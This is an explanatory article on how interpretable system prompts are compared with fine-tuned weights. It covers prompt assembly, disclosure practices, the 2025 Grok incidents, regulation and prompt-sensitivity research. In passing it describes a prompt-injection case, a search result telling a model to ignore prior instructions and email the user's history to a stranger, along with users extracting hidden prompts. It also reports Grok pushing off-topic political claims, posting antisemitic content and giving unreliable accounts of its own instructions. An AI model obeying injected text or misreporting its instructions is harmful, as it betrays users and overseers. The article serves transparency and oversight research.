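# How interpretable prompts are compared with fine-tuned weights in language models

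## Prompts, weights and three senses of interpretability

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text in reply. Developers change how it replies mainly by putting instructions into the text it receives or by training it on further data, which alters the numbers inside it. Anyone who knows the language can read the instructions, but a reader can learn nothing from the numbers alone. Engineers often choose between the two methods based on cost and quality, but the choice also matters to people who have to check a model's behaviour, because it determines what evidence they have of what the developer asked for and why the model answered as it did.

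Suppose a developer wants an assistant to answer English questions in French. The developer can put "Answer in French" before every user's message, or train the model on a thousand English questions with good French answers. If both methods work, users will notice no difference. A colleague who later wants to know why the assistant answers in French can read the three-word prompt if the developer used the first method. If the developer used the second, the colleague has a large file of numbers to examine, along with the thousand training examples if the developer kept them.

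### Tokens and prompts

Language models work on tokens, which are pieces of text often shorter than a word. Tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, which *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) puts at between ten thousand and a hundred thousand entries. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each entry in the vocabulary comes next. A decoding step then picks one, usually with some randomness, and the model repeats the computation with that token added to the sequence. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it.

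The prompt is all the text that the model receives before it answers. It includes the user's message and, in most products, a system prompt. The system prompt contains standing instructions, such as "Answer in French", that a developer or deployer places before the user's message. The prompt can also include tool definitions, retrieved evidence, memory and earlier turns of the conversation (*AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone*, 2026).

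The numbers inside the model are its weights. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the model answers. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, use a notation that keeps the two routes apart:

p_θ(y | x, s)

This is the probability that a model with weights θ and system prompt s answers query x with y. Inserted documents and earlier turns can count as part of x. Prompting changes s but not θ. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, which changes θ, and typically uses the model's default s.

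Suppose a user asks "What time is it?" and y is "Il est midi." With its default system prompt, the original model might give that answer with a probability of one in a million (the figures here are invented). Adding the French instruction to s might raise the probability to one in ten while leaving the weights untouched. Fine-tuning might raise it as much without changing the text.

### Fine-tuning by example and by reward

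Training on the thousand French answers is a case of fine-tuning on example answers. For each question, the training program computes the probability the model currently gives each token of the French answer, then shifts the weights slightly to raise those probabilities. The usual measure of progress is the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities. If a model gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss on that answer is about 0.34. The loss approaches zero as the probabilities approach one.

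Fine-tuning by reward needs no example answers. The model generates several answers to the same question, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the better ones more probable. The developer in the French case could give one point to any answer in French and none to the rest. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, uses a version that subtracts the group's average from each score. If four answers out of sixteen are in French, the average is 0.25, so each French answer ends up with 0.75 and each English answer with -0.25. If none of the sixteen is in French, every score equals the average and that question has no effect on the weights.

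Training by example leaves a set of example answers for a later reader to examine, while training by reward leaves a scoring rule and whatever the model wrote. Thinking Machines estimate that a graded answer supplies about one bit of information, however long it is, whereas the information in an example answer grows with its number of tokens.

Either kind of training can change every weight in the model. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 175 billion weights. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method that trains fewer numbers. It freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, often called an adapter. Most of a model's weights are in large matrices. For a frozen matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, the method adds the product BA, where B has d rows and r columns and A has r rows and k columns. Developers choose a small value for r, which is called the rank.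 When the model applies this matrix to a vector v of internal values, the output is W₀v + BAv instead of W₀v.

For a 4096 by 4096 matrix and a rank of 16, B and A together hold 2 × 4096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, 1/128 of the 16,777,216 in the full matrix. These numbers cover only one of the model's many matrices. Thinking Machines count 0.70 billion numbers in a rank-256 adapter on all the weight matrices of Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion weights. The count is proportional to the rank, so at rank 16 it would be about 44 million.

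"Answer in French" is about three tokens. Each is one choice from at most a hundred thousand or so, so the whole instruction holds roughly 50 bits. The adapter for a single matrix takes about two million bits at sixteen bits per number. An adapter's size depends on the dimensions of the matrices and the chosen rank, not on how much the developer asked for. Thinking Machines estimated that training by reward on mathematics problems in one of its experiments supplied at most about 320,000 bits, yet even a rank-1 adapter for that model had three million numbers to hold them.

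No single one of the 131,072 numbers stands for French, either. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that neural networks are hard to interpret because they have vast numbers of weights, which do not individually correspond to features of the world. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, describe the changes that fine-tuning makes as "not generally interpretable", but they and others have begun to build methods that put such changes into words. *Imprint Reader* (2026) reports that this is feasible but not yet reliable.

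### Three questions that come apart

People who say that prompts are interpretable and weights are not may be using "interpretable" in any of three senses. Something may be legible, meaning that a person can read and understand it without special tools. It may be a complete record, containing every instruction that acted on the model in a given case. Or it may explain the output, accounting for why the model gave that answer rather than another. These senses are easy to confuse because a short English instruction seems to satisfy all three. Small changes to the French example show that they are distinct.

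Suppose a user asks a question in English and gets a very short answer in French. The developer's log shows only the system prompt, "Answer in French". The software also inserted a help page containing the line "Keep replies under twenty words", but the log omits that page. The log is legible but incomplete, so a reader can't tell from it why the answer was so short. It does explain the choice of language. If the developer deletes the instruction, runs the same query again and gets English, then the instruction made the difference. Such gaps arise easily in agents, which are systems that call a model repeatedly to carry out a task. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes software that selects the context and compresses it to fit a length limit before the model receives it, so what the user typed may be a small part of the prompt.

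Suppose the log is complete and the user writes in French. The assistant answers in French, and anyone can read the instruction "Answer in French" in the log. The instruction may still explain very little, because most assistants reply in the language of the question. Comparing the probability of a French answer under the system prompt with its probability under the default one shows how much the instruction contributed. If the probabilities are 98 per cent and 97 per cent, it contributed almost nothing in this case, even though it is clear and the log is complete.

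An instruction can also explain one feature of an answer without explaining the others. If an assistant told to answer in French gives the wrong departure time for a train, the instruction explains why the answer is in French but not why the time is wrong. When decoding involves random sampling, the same weights and prompt can yield different answers on two runs. The prompt can explain the probabilities from which both answers were drawn, but not why the answers differ.

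A record can be complete without being legible. Developers sometimes let a computer search for the prompt that best produces a desired answer, and Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, observe that such searches consistently end in unintelligible strings of tokens. A log that preserves the whole prompt, string included, omits nothing, and a person still cannot read it. (Soft prompts, which replace tokens with trained vectors, do not even consist of words.)

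The adapter shows that explanation does not depend on legibility either. Because the adapter is added to frozen weights, the developer can subtract it and recover the original model. If the assistant answers English questions in French with the adapter and in English without it, then the adapter explains the French by the same test that the three words passed, even though its numbers are still hard to read. This is explanation only in a thin sense, because it identifies what made the difference but not how the numbers or the words produced it inside the model.

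Training data is harder to classify. A reader can understand each of the thousand French answers but has to infer what the developer wanted from them. If the answers are also all brief and address the user formally, the reader cannot tell whether the developer asked for this or whether it reflects who happened to write them. In practice, fine-tuning datasets are often unpublished or too large to work with directly, as Goel and colleagues point out. Even someone who reads the data may find no sign of what a model will learn from it. Hu, Koyejo and Potts study datasets of number sequences produced by a model that was instructed to love cats in its system prompt. Training another copy of the model on these sequences can pass on the preference, although someone who inspects the data will see only numbers.

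### The hope and the doubts

*The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) gives an early statement of what people hope for from prompts. It says an ideally interpretable prompt would consist of natural language that clearly describes the task, explicitly requests some result or action, and "makes it easy to understand why the prompt elicited such ...". "Answer in French" is plain language and makes an explicit request, but whether it explains the behavior depends on the query, since a user who writes in French might get a French answer anyway. The description covers legibility and explanation but not completeness, so a prompt could satisfy it even if a line in an inserted document partly caused the behavior.

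Prompts can be easier to interpret than weights because they are written in human language. Holtzman and Tan (2025) argue in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* that linguistic descriptions fit the concepts people already use, which makes findings about prompts easier to understand and act on than findings about a model's internals. When a developer adapts a model through text alone, colleagues can also read the changes. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) does this with a written playbook of strategies that grows as the system gains experience. *DeepEdu-F* (2026), which builds on the method, describes the adaptation as taking place "entirely in inspectable context" with the weights unchanged. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that similar designs have a safety benefit, because if an agent stores its goals and plans as sentences, people can read them and stop the agent before it acts on a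 dangerous one.

There is evidence, however, that models do not respond to text as a human reader would. Small and seemingly meaningless changes to a prompt can alter the output drastically, a problem that researchers call brittleness. Holtzman and Tan give the hypothetical example of a comma that seems meaningless to a person but whose placement moves a model's accuracy on a mathematics problem from 40 to 80 per cent. They think such sensitivity should be studied and is not a reason to dismiss prompts, but it does mean that a person can understand a prompt without knowing what effect it will have. Every answer also depends on the model's weights. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concede that the network which turns a written goal into a plan has many uninterpretable elements. They reply that human planning also depends on connections between neurons that nobody can interpret, and people still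 explain one another's actions by their reasons. How far that comparison holds depends on whether the sentences in a model's prompt govern its behaviour as reliably as a person's reasons govern theirs.

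## What a system prompt records and what it leaves out

To judge whether the sentences in a prompt govern a model's behaviour, a person needs to see them, but most people who use or inspect a language model see only some of them. Several parties write the text the model receives, often without seeing one another's contributions, and a published system prompt usually contains only what one party wrote.

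### How software assembles the prompt

Suppose a rail company builds a travel assistant on a model it rents from an AI company, and wants the assistant to answer in French. When a traveller types "When does the next train to Lyon leave?", the model receives much more than that question.

The AI company can insert its own text ahead of anything the rail company writes. The programmer Simon Willison, in *54 posts tagged "system-prompts"*, describes a test from August 2025 that exposed such text. He asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API, which lets developers send text to a model from their own software. The model gave the right date, which its weights could not have supplied. He then added a system prompt, "speak french", and got the same date in French, so his instruction had joined the hidden text without replacing it. Another user, Tommy Hughes, got the model to produce what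 looked like the hidden text. It included the date, a default wordiness of 3 on a scale from 1 to 10, and a rule that requests about length from developers and users take priority. Willison could not confirm the wording, but he thought it was probably accurate because similar text had leaked from ChatGPT before.

The rail company's system prompt, "Answer in French", comes next, together with descriptions of the tools that the model may use. A tool is a program, such as a timetable search, that the model can call by writing a request in a set format. Developers describe in ordinary sentences what each tool does and when to use it, and they sometimes include consequential instructions. Willison logged a description from Claude Code, the coding assistant of the AI company Anthropic, for a second agent that the model could send on searches. It stated that the user would not see that agent's results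 and that the model should generally trust them.

If the product has a memory, the software also inserts notes from earlier conversations and any standing preferences the user has set. The traveller's question follows. When the model calls the timetable search, the software appends the result and the model continues from the longer text. Anyone who writes a web page can add text to the prompt through search results. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) reproduces an example in which a search for a basketball score returns one result with the score and another with a command to ignore previous instructions and email the user's conversation history to a stranger. Software can also add text after the user's message. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a feature that keeps the agent working towards a goal, largely by inserting stored prompts at the end of each turn.

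Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, call the layers of instructions a prompt stack. The model provider's rules rank highest, followed by the developer's and then the user's. OpenAI calls this ranking a chain of command in its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, and puts at the top some rules that neither developers nor users can override. Models learn the ranking in training, so it is stored in the weights. Someone who read the whole prompt would still need to know which instruction should take priority. Whether models follow the ranking has to be tested by experiment.

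The rail company can read its own instructions but not the text the provider adds. The traveller sees only the question and the answer. The author of a retrieved web page sees neither of these, and may not know that a model has read the page. In the French case in the previous section, one person wrote one instruction and kept it. Here an answer can reflect the wishes of four or five parties, and none of them could produce a complete record by publishing everything they wrote.

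Even a single party's text may vary between conversations. Developers often write a template that software fills in when someone uses the model. The prompt template that the AI company xAI published for its chatbot Grok in May 2025 adds a line about web search only if the user has not disabled search, and several lines about memory only if memory is on. Two people who use Grok on the same day can therefore get different prompts from the same published file.

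### Who publishes what

Most providers keep their system prompts confidential, and many instruct their models to refuse requests for them. According to a review by Neumann and colleagues, companies usually justify this by saying they want to protect proprietary information, make it harder for attackers to extract or subvert the instructions, and preserve safety constraints. Neumann, Pi and Singh surveyed 109 people, who overwhelmingly said they wanted transparency about system prompts. The respondents cared particularly about privacy protection and freedom from bias, and their views on what counted as meaningful control varied with the aspect of the system's behaviour in question. Few of them may ever read a system prompt, but one attentive reader can help many others, as Willison does by tracking every revision that Anthropic publishes.

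The table summarises published practice, using Anthropic's *System prompts*, Willison's posts up to September 2026, and a July 2025 company-by-company survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. The entries on the chat products of OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek are based on that survey.

| Company | What a reader can find | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One version of the core prompt for the Claude chat apps, with dated revisions | Versions used with web search; tool descriptions; Claude Code and Cowork |
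| xAI | Prompt templates for the Grok assistant and the bot on X | At least one instruction that xAI later blamed for an incident |
| OpenAI | Instructions for Codex | Prompts for ChatGPT; text added to API requests |
| Google | The prompt in its open-source coding agent, Gemini CLI | Prompts for its main chat products |
| Mistral | Prompts in its open-source coding agent, Vibe | |
| Meta, DeepSeek | Model weights, which let whoever hosts the model write the prompt | Prompts of their own hosted services |

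Willison wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to publish the prompts of its chat products, but xAI also keeps a repository of its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. SourcePulse's listing, *grok-prompts*, described the repository as still available about a year after it was created. The repository's files have not always matched the prompts in use.

OpenAI, Google and Mistral disclose more about their coding agents than about their chatbots, while Anthropic discloses more about its chatbots. The three companies' choice may be partly because a coding agent runs on the user's own computer, where a determined user can read its instructions anyway.

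Anthropic's archive of published system prompts goes back to July 2024 and is useful mainly because it has dates. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) compared the prompts of two successive models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. The newer prompt has a long section forbidding the model to reproduce lyrics. It appeared within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic, and Willison doubts that the timing was a coincidence. Such comparisons are good evidence of what the company wanted and roughly when that changed.

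Comparing the Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 prompts also briefly misled Willison. The Fable 5 prompt instructed the model to give an abusive user one warning before using a tool that ends the conversation. The Fable 5.1 prompt doesn't mention the tool, which suggested that Anthropic had withdrawn it. But when Willison asked the model about the tool, it described detailed rules for using it and attributed them to separate blocks of text that the software adds depending on which features are switched on. A model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence, but Anthropic states on its page that it publishes one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off, and that other chats use unpublished versions.

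### Checking the published text against the text in use

The easiest check is to ask the model for its prompt. Willison did this in July 2025 with ChatGPT's study mode, which OpenAI had built by writing custom instructions with teachers. He tried several approaches and got the same text each time, so he concluded that it was probably the real prompt. Agreement between attempts is some evidence, because an invented text would probably vary, but it is weaker evidence if the model can search the web. When a screenshot appeared to show the prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok, Willison pointed out that the model might have searched the web and found the prompt of ordinary Grok 4. In that case, a match between the output and the published file would not show which prompt Grok 4 Heavy used.

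Intercepting the prompt is more reliable where possible. A program called claude-trace alters the functions that Claude Code uses to send data over the network, then saves every request and reply to a file. The file contains the exact text that left the computer, including tool descriptions. It would not show anything the provider's servers add afterwards, such as the date that GPT-5 received. A chat website can assemble the whole prompt on the company's servers, so users may be able to intercept only their own messages.

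Outsiders can also look for traces of the published text in the model's answers. The Fable 5.1 prompt contains a worked example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. The model declines to draw Sonic, a copyrighted character, and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. Willison sent the parent's request and received nearly the same reply, including the skateboarding axolotl. The match is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the example had almost certainly reached the model through either the prompt or training.

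These methods can confirm that a passage is in use, but they can't rule out other passages alongside it. To do that, an auditor would need the provider's log of the full text sent to the model in particular conversations. The log would also need timestamps, because companies revise prompts often enough that outsiders struggle to work out which version was active on a given day.

### Grok in May 2025

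xAI began publishing Grok's prompts after a change that nobody outside the company could see. According to xAI, someone altered the prompt of the Grok bot on the social network X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. Grok then began to raise "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that a South African court has called imagined, in answers to questions about other things. Nolan and Smith (2025), in *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'*, quote several of these answers. A user asked how many times the television channel HBO had changed its name. Grok gave a count and then, with no transition, added a paragraph about attacks on white farmers and the anti-apartheid song "Kill the Boer". Another user wanted a message from Pope Leo explained in the terms of the video game Fortnite, and that answer also ended in South Africa.

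Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photograph from a dog show and asked whether it was true. The reply began with the genocide claim. Chatbot answers usually vary, but these made nearly identical points whatever the question, so Golbeck inferred that someone had "hard-coded" the response and had made it appear more often than intended (Associated Press, in Newsday, 2025). She had no access to the prompt, but her conclusion was close to the one xAI announced later that day.

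In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI attributed the episode to an "unauthorized modification" of Grok's prompt that directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic, in breach of company policies. Whoever made the change had bypassed xAI's required review. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It did not name the person or give technical details of the change. Earlier, in February, an instruction had led Grok to censor criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump, and an xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone.

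The wording people usually quote as the May instruction came from Grok itself. Landymore, in *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants*, reports that the Princeton professor Zeynep Tufekci shared an exchange in which Grok produced what it presented as its verbatim prompt. The text directs Grok to accept the genocide narrative as real, acknowledge the complexity of the issue, and reflect this perspective "even if the query is unrelated". That last clause would explain the answers about HBO and the dog show, but Tufekci warned that the model might have made the text up. The supposed prompt also doesn't fully fit the outputs, since the HBO answer expressed scepticism about both sides and reported that courts and experts disagreed with the claim.

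Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, thought that Grok had inferred the wording from the available evidence and that the actual instruction was somewhere other than Grok's system prompt. He pointed to answers in which Grok referred to a "Post Analysis". On his theory, a separate model with access to web and X searches wrote this analysis, and the software inserted it into Grok's prompt. If xAI had given the political instruction to that other model, Grok could have received text full of references to South Africa even though its own system prompt didn't contain the instruction.

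After Fraser wrote, xAI said in a statement that the change was made to the bot's prompt, which favours the simpler account. The statement does not settle the matter, because "prompt" can mean either the standing instructions or everything the model receives. The difference affects the remedy, because publishing the system prompt would reveal an instruction written there but not one given to another model upstream.

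Grok's explanations of its own conduct add little. It blamed its creators when Nolan and Smith asked, and it blamed an unnamed rogue employee in a reply that VentureBeat quotes alongside xAI's statement. In one exchange that Landymore describes, Grok cited users' posts and press reports as evidence that someone had tampered with it, so it may only have been repeating other people's guesses.

### Grok in July 2025

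Over the weekend of 4 July 2025, xAI added a line to Grok's system prompt instructing it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the line the same day, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Outsiders found the line in the public repository, and Willison's best guess was that it and a neighbouring line had caused the posts, but xAI later named a different cause.

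In its apology xAI traced the episode to an update of the code "upstream" of the bot. iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* both quote the statement. For 16 hours, obsolete code had made Grok susceptible to the posts of X users, including extremist ones. xAI's account also blamed some prompt text, including a sentence to the effect that Grok tells it like it is and is not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison looked for this sentence in the history of the published prompts and did not find it. He put the gap down to xAI's practice of updating the repository by hand. (Neumann, Pi and Singh write that xAI blamed "unauthorized changes" for the July posts, but that was its explanation for May.)

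The statement describes the faulty code as independent of the underlying language model. That claim concerns where the change was made and doesn't establish how much the weights contributed. The programmer Ian Bicking argued that a small change to the prompt cannot push other companies' models into racism. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, pointed to the unfiltered online text used in the first stage of training such models. If they are right, even a complete copy of the prompt would have left much of the behavior unexplained.

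In another Grok problem from the same week, Grok 4 sometimes searched X for Elon Musk's views before giving its opinion on controversial subjects, although nothing in the published prompt told it to. According to xAI, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and that xAI had built it, so it looked up what the company or its owner thought. xAI added a line to the prompt requiring Grok to form its views independently and, as The Decoder (2025) reports, said that a fix to the model itself was coming.

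### The case for publishing prompts and specifications

*Make The Prompt Public*, an essay from the AI Futures Project, uses the May incident to argue that companies should have to publish their prompts. It argues that the prompt is the easiest place for a rogue employee, or an impulsive chief executive, to slant a model's answers, because one person can change a prompt in minutes, whereas retraining takes weeks or months and many people. If prompts were public, everyone could see such a change and judge it. The essay also describes an earlier case in which Google's Gemini produced images of racially diverse Vikings and Nazi soldiers. People traced these images to a line in the prompt that asked for different genders and ethnicities in every picture of people. The prompt then told Gemini not to reveal the guidelines.

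The proposal has an obvious gap, as the forecasters acknowledge in their essay. A company with a patient plan to manipulate opinion could build the slant into the model by fine-tuning. The result would probably be subtler than Grok's outbursts, and no rule about prompts would cover it. The forecasters therefore want companies to publish their specifications as well, the documents that describe the values and conduct they want from a model. Staff and AI systems turn a specification into thousands of questions and answers, and the company then trains the model on them, by example and by reward. The forecasters think that releasing all of that material would be impractical and that few outsiders could work through it, but the specification itself is short enough to read. At least two companies already publish theirs more or less in full, OpenAI as its Model Spec and Anthropic as what it calls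 a constitution.

A specification can show what the developer asked for, which neither training data nor weights can. If it asked only for French, it would be clear that the developer had not asked for the thousand French answers in the earlier example to be brief or formal. A specification would also show what the developer had decided about conflicts, which a set of examples may never include. In the essay's example, a great deal could depend on whether the wording requires an AI to follow its company's chief executive even against its usual ethical rules, or to follow the company only through normal procedures and never into illegal acts.

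A specification is still a statement of aims. Staff and AI systems choose the training examples that represent it, and training on those examples may not produce the conduct it describes. A system prompt is part of the model's input each time it answers, but a specification need not be. If it isn't, deleting a sentence from it after training would not change the model's answers.

Companies might also publish one prompt and use another. The forecasters reply that ordinary law covers this. Food companies could lie about calories, and banks about the safety of deposits, but most are honest about most things because regulators, investors and journalists punish an explicit lie more harshly than silence. Protecting whistleblowers would help, since a company would need staff to train its model to a secret specification. Publishing a false specification could also expose the company to securities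 fraud charges. Companies could black out dangerous passages, such as a list of the worst bomb-making techniques, if they explained the omission and had credible outsiders vouch for it.

This reply is persuasive about deliberate deception by a company, but it fits the Grok cases less well. xAI said an employee acted without authority in May, and in July the published prompts lacked a relevant sentence, perhaps only because nobody had copied it over. The threat of a fraud charge does little to prevent an oversight. Publishing each prompt automatically when it goes into use, as Willison recommended to xAI, would do more.

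### Disclosure rules in the United States and Europe

Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, requires US federal agencies to procure only language models that are truthful when users seek facts or analysis and that are ideologically neutral. Under the neutrality principle, developers may not intentionally encode partisan judgments in a model's outputs unless a user's prompt calls for them or the end user can readily see them. Vendors may show compliance by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents. The order also asks that the government's guidance avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose model weights.

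The Office of Management and Budget issued that guidance in December 2025 as memorandum M-26-04. According to the review by Neumann and colleagues, vendors must at least supply the standard summary documents known as model, system or data cards, which usually omit the system prompt. Depending on the planned use, agencies may also ask for information on training, evaluations, enterprise-level controls and changes made by third parties. The memorandum mentions system prompts under each of these headings except evaluations. Neumann and colleagues infer from this that the government considers it enough to read a prompt without testing what it does. The memorandum does recognise that several parties may each have added a layer of instructions.

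The European Union published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. The code is voluntary and helps companies meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security asks providers of the most advanced models, those that pose systemic risks, for a model specification. This must state the principles the model is meant to follow, how they rank, the topics on which it should refuse, and the system prompt. Evaluators receive the specification with their other materials, so they can compare what the company intended with what the model does. In this respect the code asks for more than the American memorandum, but it doesn't cover the layers that other companies add, or require a log of changes or a new evaluation when the prompt changes. A filing under such a code could therefore be accurate when submitted but contain no record of a later update like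 xAI's, which lasted 16 hours.

Fine-tuning is a harder problem for the American approach. A vendor could put a political slant into the weights, write a neutral system prompt, and submit the prompt as evidence of neutrality. The prompt would be genuine, so an agency would discover the slant only by testing the model's answers.

### Intent and performance

Neumann, Sargeant and Singh examined whether research supports these rules' reliance on prompts. They searched the Scopus database for work from 2022 to 2025 and found 923 records. After removing duplicates and other unsuitable entries, they read 746 abstracts and 373 full papers, and kept 287. From each they extracted explicit claims about what system-level instructions can do, then coded each claim by its goal and by whether the paper said instructions help or hinder that goal. Six of the eight resulting categories concern the system: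 alignment with someone's values, accessibility, adaptability, performance, stability and security. The other two concern how to write and maintain the prompt and how to audit it.

The papers disagree in every category. On accessibility, for instance, one paper describes developers who "instantly govern model behaviour" by editing a prompt, while another warns that users are "essentially operating blind" because they can read the instruction but cannot predict its effect. Some papers report that explicit priorities keep behaviour stable, while others find that models follow lower-ranked instructions more reliably than higher-ranked ones.

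The review collects claims rather than pooling measurements, so it can't show how often prompts fail. Some of the contradictions may reflect differences between models, since systems changed greatly between 2022 and 2025 and the review does not trace how claims shifted over those years. It does show that a regulator could find published support for almost any view of what a system prompt achieves.

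The authors also searched for policy documents that substantively address system-level instructions and found eight: the two American texts, the European code, three British documents, an Australian procurement trial and a draft testing guide from Singapore. The Singaporean draft proposes testing how system prompts affect behaviours such as disclosing data. One of the British documents asks public bodies to record system prompts alongside models and datasets. The authors argue that prompt-based governance assumes people can infer a developer's intent from the text and predict the model's behaviour from it. They conclude that neither assumption reliably holds.

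In a later article, *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) put the objection more sharply, warning that oversight centred on prompts may lead to "the certification of intent rather than performance". A provider could submit well-written instructions that satisfy every formal criterion while the model ignores them. Neumann and colleagues accept that prompts are useful as a record of who changed what, when and why, but they want providers to add evidence of what each instruction does and to gather it again whenever the prompt or its setting changes.

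The criticism is fair when a scheme accepts a prompt as proof of how a model behaves. The Grok cases suggest that it is, if anything, too generous, because certifying intent requires everything the developer asked for, and the public text in July 2025 did not include all of it. The criticism applies less to the AI Futures Project, which aimed to make secret instructions hard to hide. The text itself is the evidence needed for that purpose, provided it is current and complete.

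Some developers already produce the kind of evidence that Neumann and colleagues want. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on harmful requests both on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, and through the API without a system prompt. The model handled the requests better on claude.ai, in both single exchanges and longer conversations. In the notation of the previous section, Anthropic changed s and left θ alone, so the difference can be credited to the prompt, but reading the safety instructions would not have shown how large it was.

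## Whether models do what their prompts say

Anthropic compared Claude Opus 5 with and without its safety instructions. This is a deletion test, the simplest of several ways to find out how much an instruction contributes. Other tests replace the instruction with other text or add an instruction that conflicts with it. In all of them, the experimenter keeps the weights fixed, changes the prompt and compares the answers.

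The travel assistant may follow "Answer in French" in its system prompt because of what the words mean. In that case, a paraphrase such as "Reply only in French" should change nothing. Deleting the instruction, or replacing it with an irrelevant sentence about railway history, should bring back English answers to English questions. A misleading instruction, "Answer in German", should produce German. The experimenter can also contradict the instruction by having the user ask for English, and see which request the model follows. If the model still answers in French when the sentence about railway history replaces the instruction, the instruction's meaning wasn't producing the French. If the model stops answering in French under the paraphrase, it depends on exact wording in a way that a reader of the prompt would not expect.

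### Irrelevant and misleading instructions

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, applied these tests to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet" does not imply that someone found such weapons there. The main dataset was RTE, a collection of such sentence pairs with yes-or-no answers. Guessing gets about half of them right.

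Webson and Pavlick wrote more than 30 templates, which are texts with slots for the two sentences. Instructive templates contain the right question, such as whether the first sentence justifies saying the second. Moderately misleading templates contain a related question, such as whether the second sentence paraphrases the first. Extremely misleading ones contain an unrelated question, such as whether the text is sports news or whether it is French. Irrelevant templates add a remark on another subject, such as what happens to stock if bonito flakes boil too long, and null templates add nothing. Webson and Pavlick also used 13 pairs of target words, the two words that count as answers. These included "yes" and "no", near-synonyms such as "true" and "false", arbitrary pairs such as "cat" and "dog", and reversed pairs in which "no" means yes. Combining templates and target words gave more than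 390 prompts.

The models ranged in size from ALBERT, with 235 million weights, to GPT-3, with 175 billion. Between them were versions of Google's T5 and of T0. T0 is T5 fine-tuned on more than 60 datasets, none of them about inference, phrased as hundreds of human-written prompts. T0++ is a version of T0 trained on still more datasets. In most runs, the experimenters fine-tuned the model on a few solved examples in one template, then measured its accuracy on new pairs in the same template. OpenAI's quotas made fine-tuning GPT-3 this way impractical, so they put 16 solved examples in its prompt instead.

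The table gives median accuracy in per cent with "yes" and "no" as target words. The last two rows, where the models saw no examples, show the median of the scores listed for the individual templates.

| Model | Solved examples | Instructive | Moderately misleading | Extremely misleading | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 32 | 70.2 | 65.2 | 70.8 | 72.9 |
| T0, 3 billion weights | 32 | 75.5 | 74.9 | 72.6 | 76.0 |
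| GPT-3 | 16 | 65.3 | 65.0 | 61.7 | 61.0 |
| T0++, 11 billion weights | 16 | 83.2 | 81.6 | 80.5 | 82.7 |
| T0, 3 billion weights | 0 | 64.8 | 64.6 | 64.6 | 57.0 |
| T0++, 11 billion weights | 0 | 82.3 | 73.3 | 65.0 | 50.9 |

With examples, the models did about as well with irrelevant templates, such as the remark about bonito flakes, as with instructive ones. GPT-3 showed a four-point gap, but it was not statistically significant. Misleading templates did some harm, but ALBERT did worse with the moderately misleading ones and T0 with the extremely misleading ones. The models did worst with null templates, so they did use the text that the other templates insert, including its punctuation. Removing the quotation marks and question marks from the irrelevant templates substantially lowered the accuracy of ALBERT and T0, while removing them from the instructive templates made no significant difference.

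The target words mattered far more than the templates. Swapping "yes" and "no" in ALBERT's best instructive template lowered its score by 22.2 points after 32 examples. T0 also learned faster from a misleading question with "yes" and "no" as answers than from a clear question with "cat" and "dog".

The results with examples are weaker evidence about instructions than they look, because the solved examples already showed the models what to do and left the template little to add. A person given 32 marked answers and a wrong instruction might also learn to ignore the instruction. The trials without examples are a fairer test, but most of the models, including GPT-3, scored barely above chance in them with any template. Only the T0 family could do the task without examples. The smallest T0 did as well with misleading questions as with proper ones, but T0++ scored differently in every template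 category, the only model to do so, falling from 82 per cent with instructive templates to 51 per cent with irrelevant ones.

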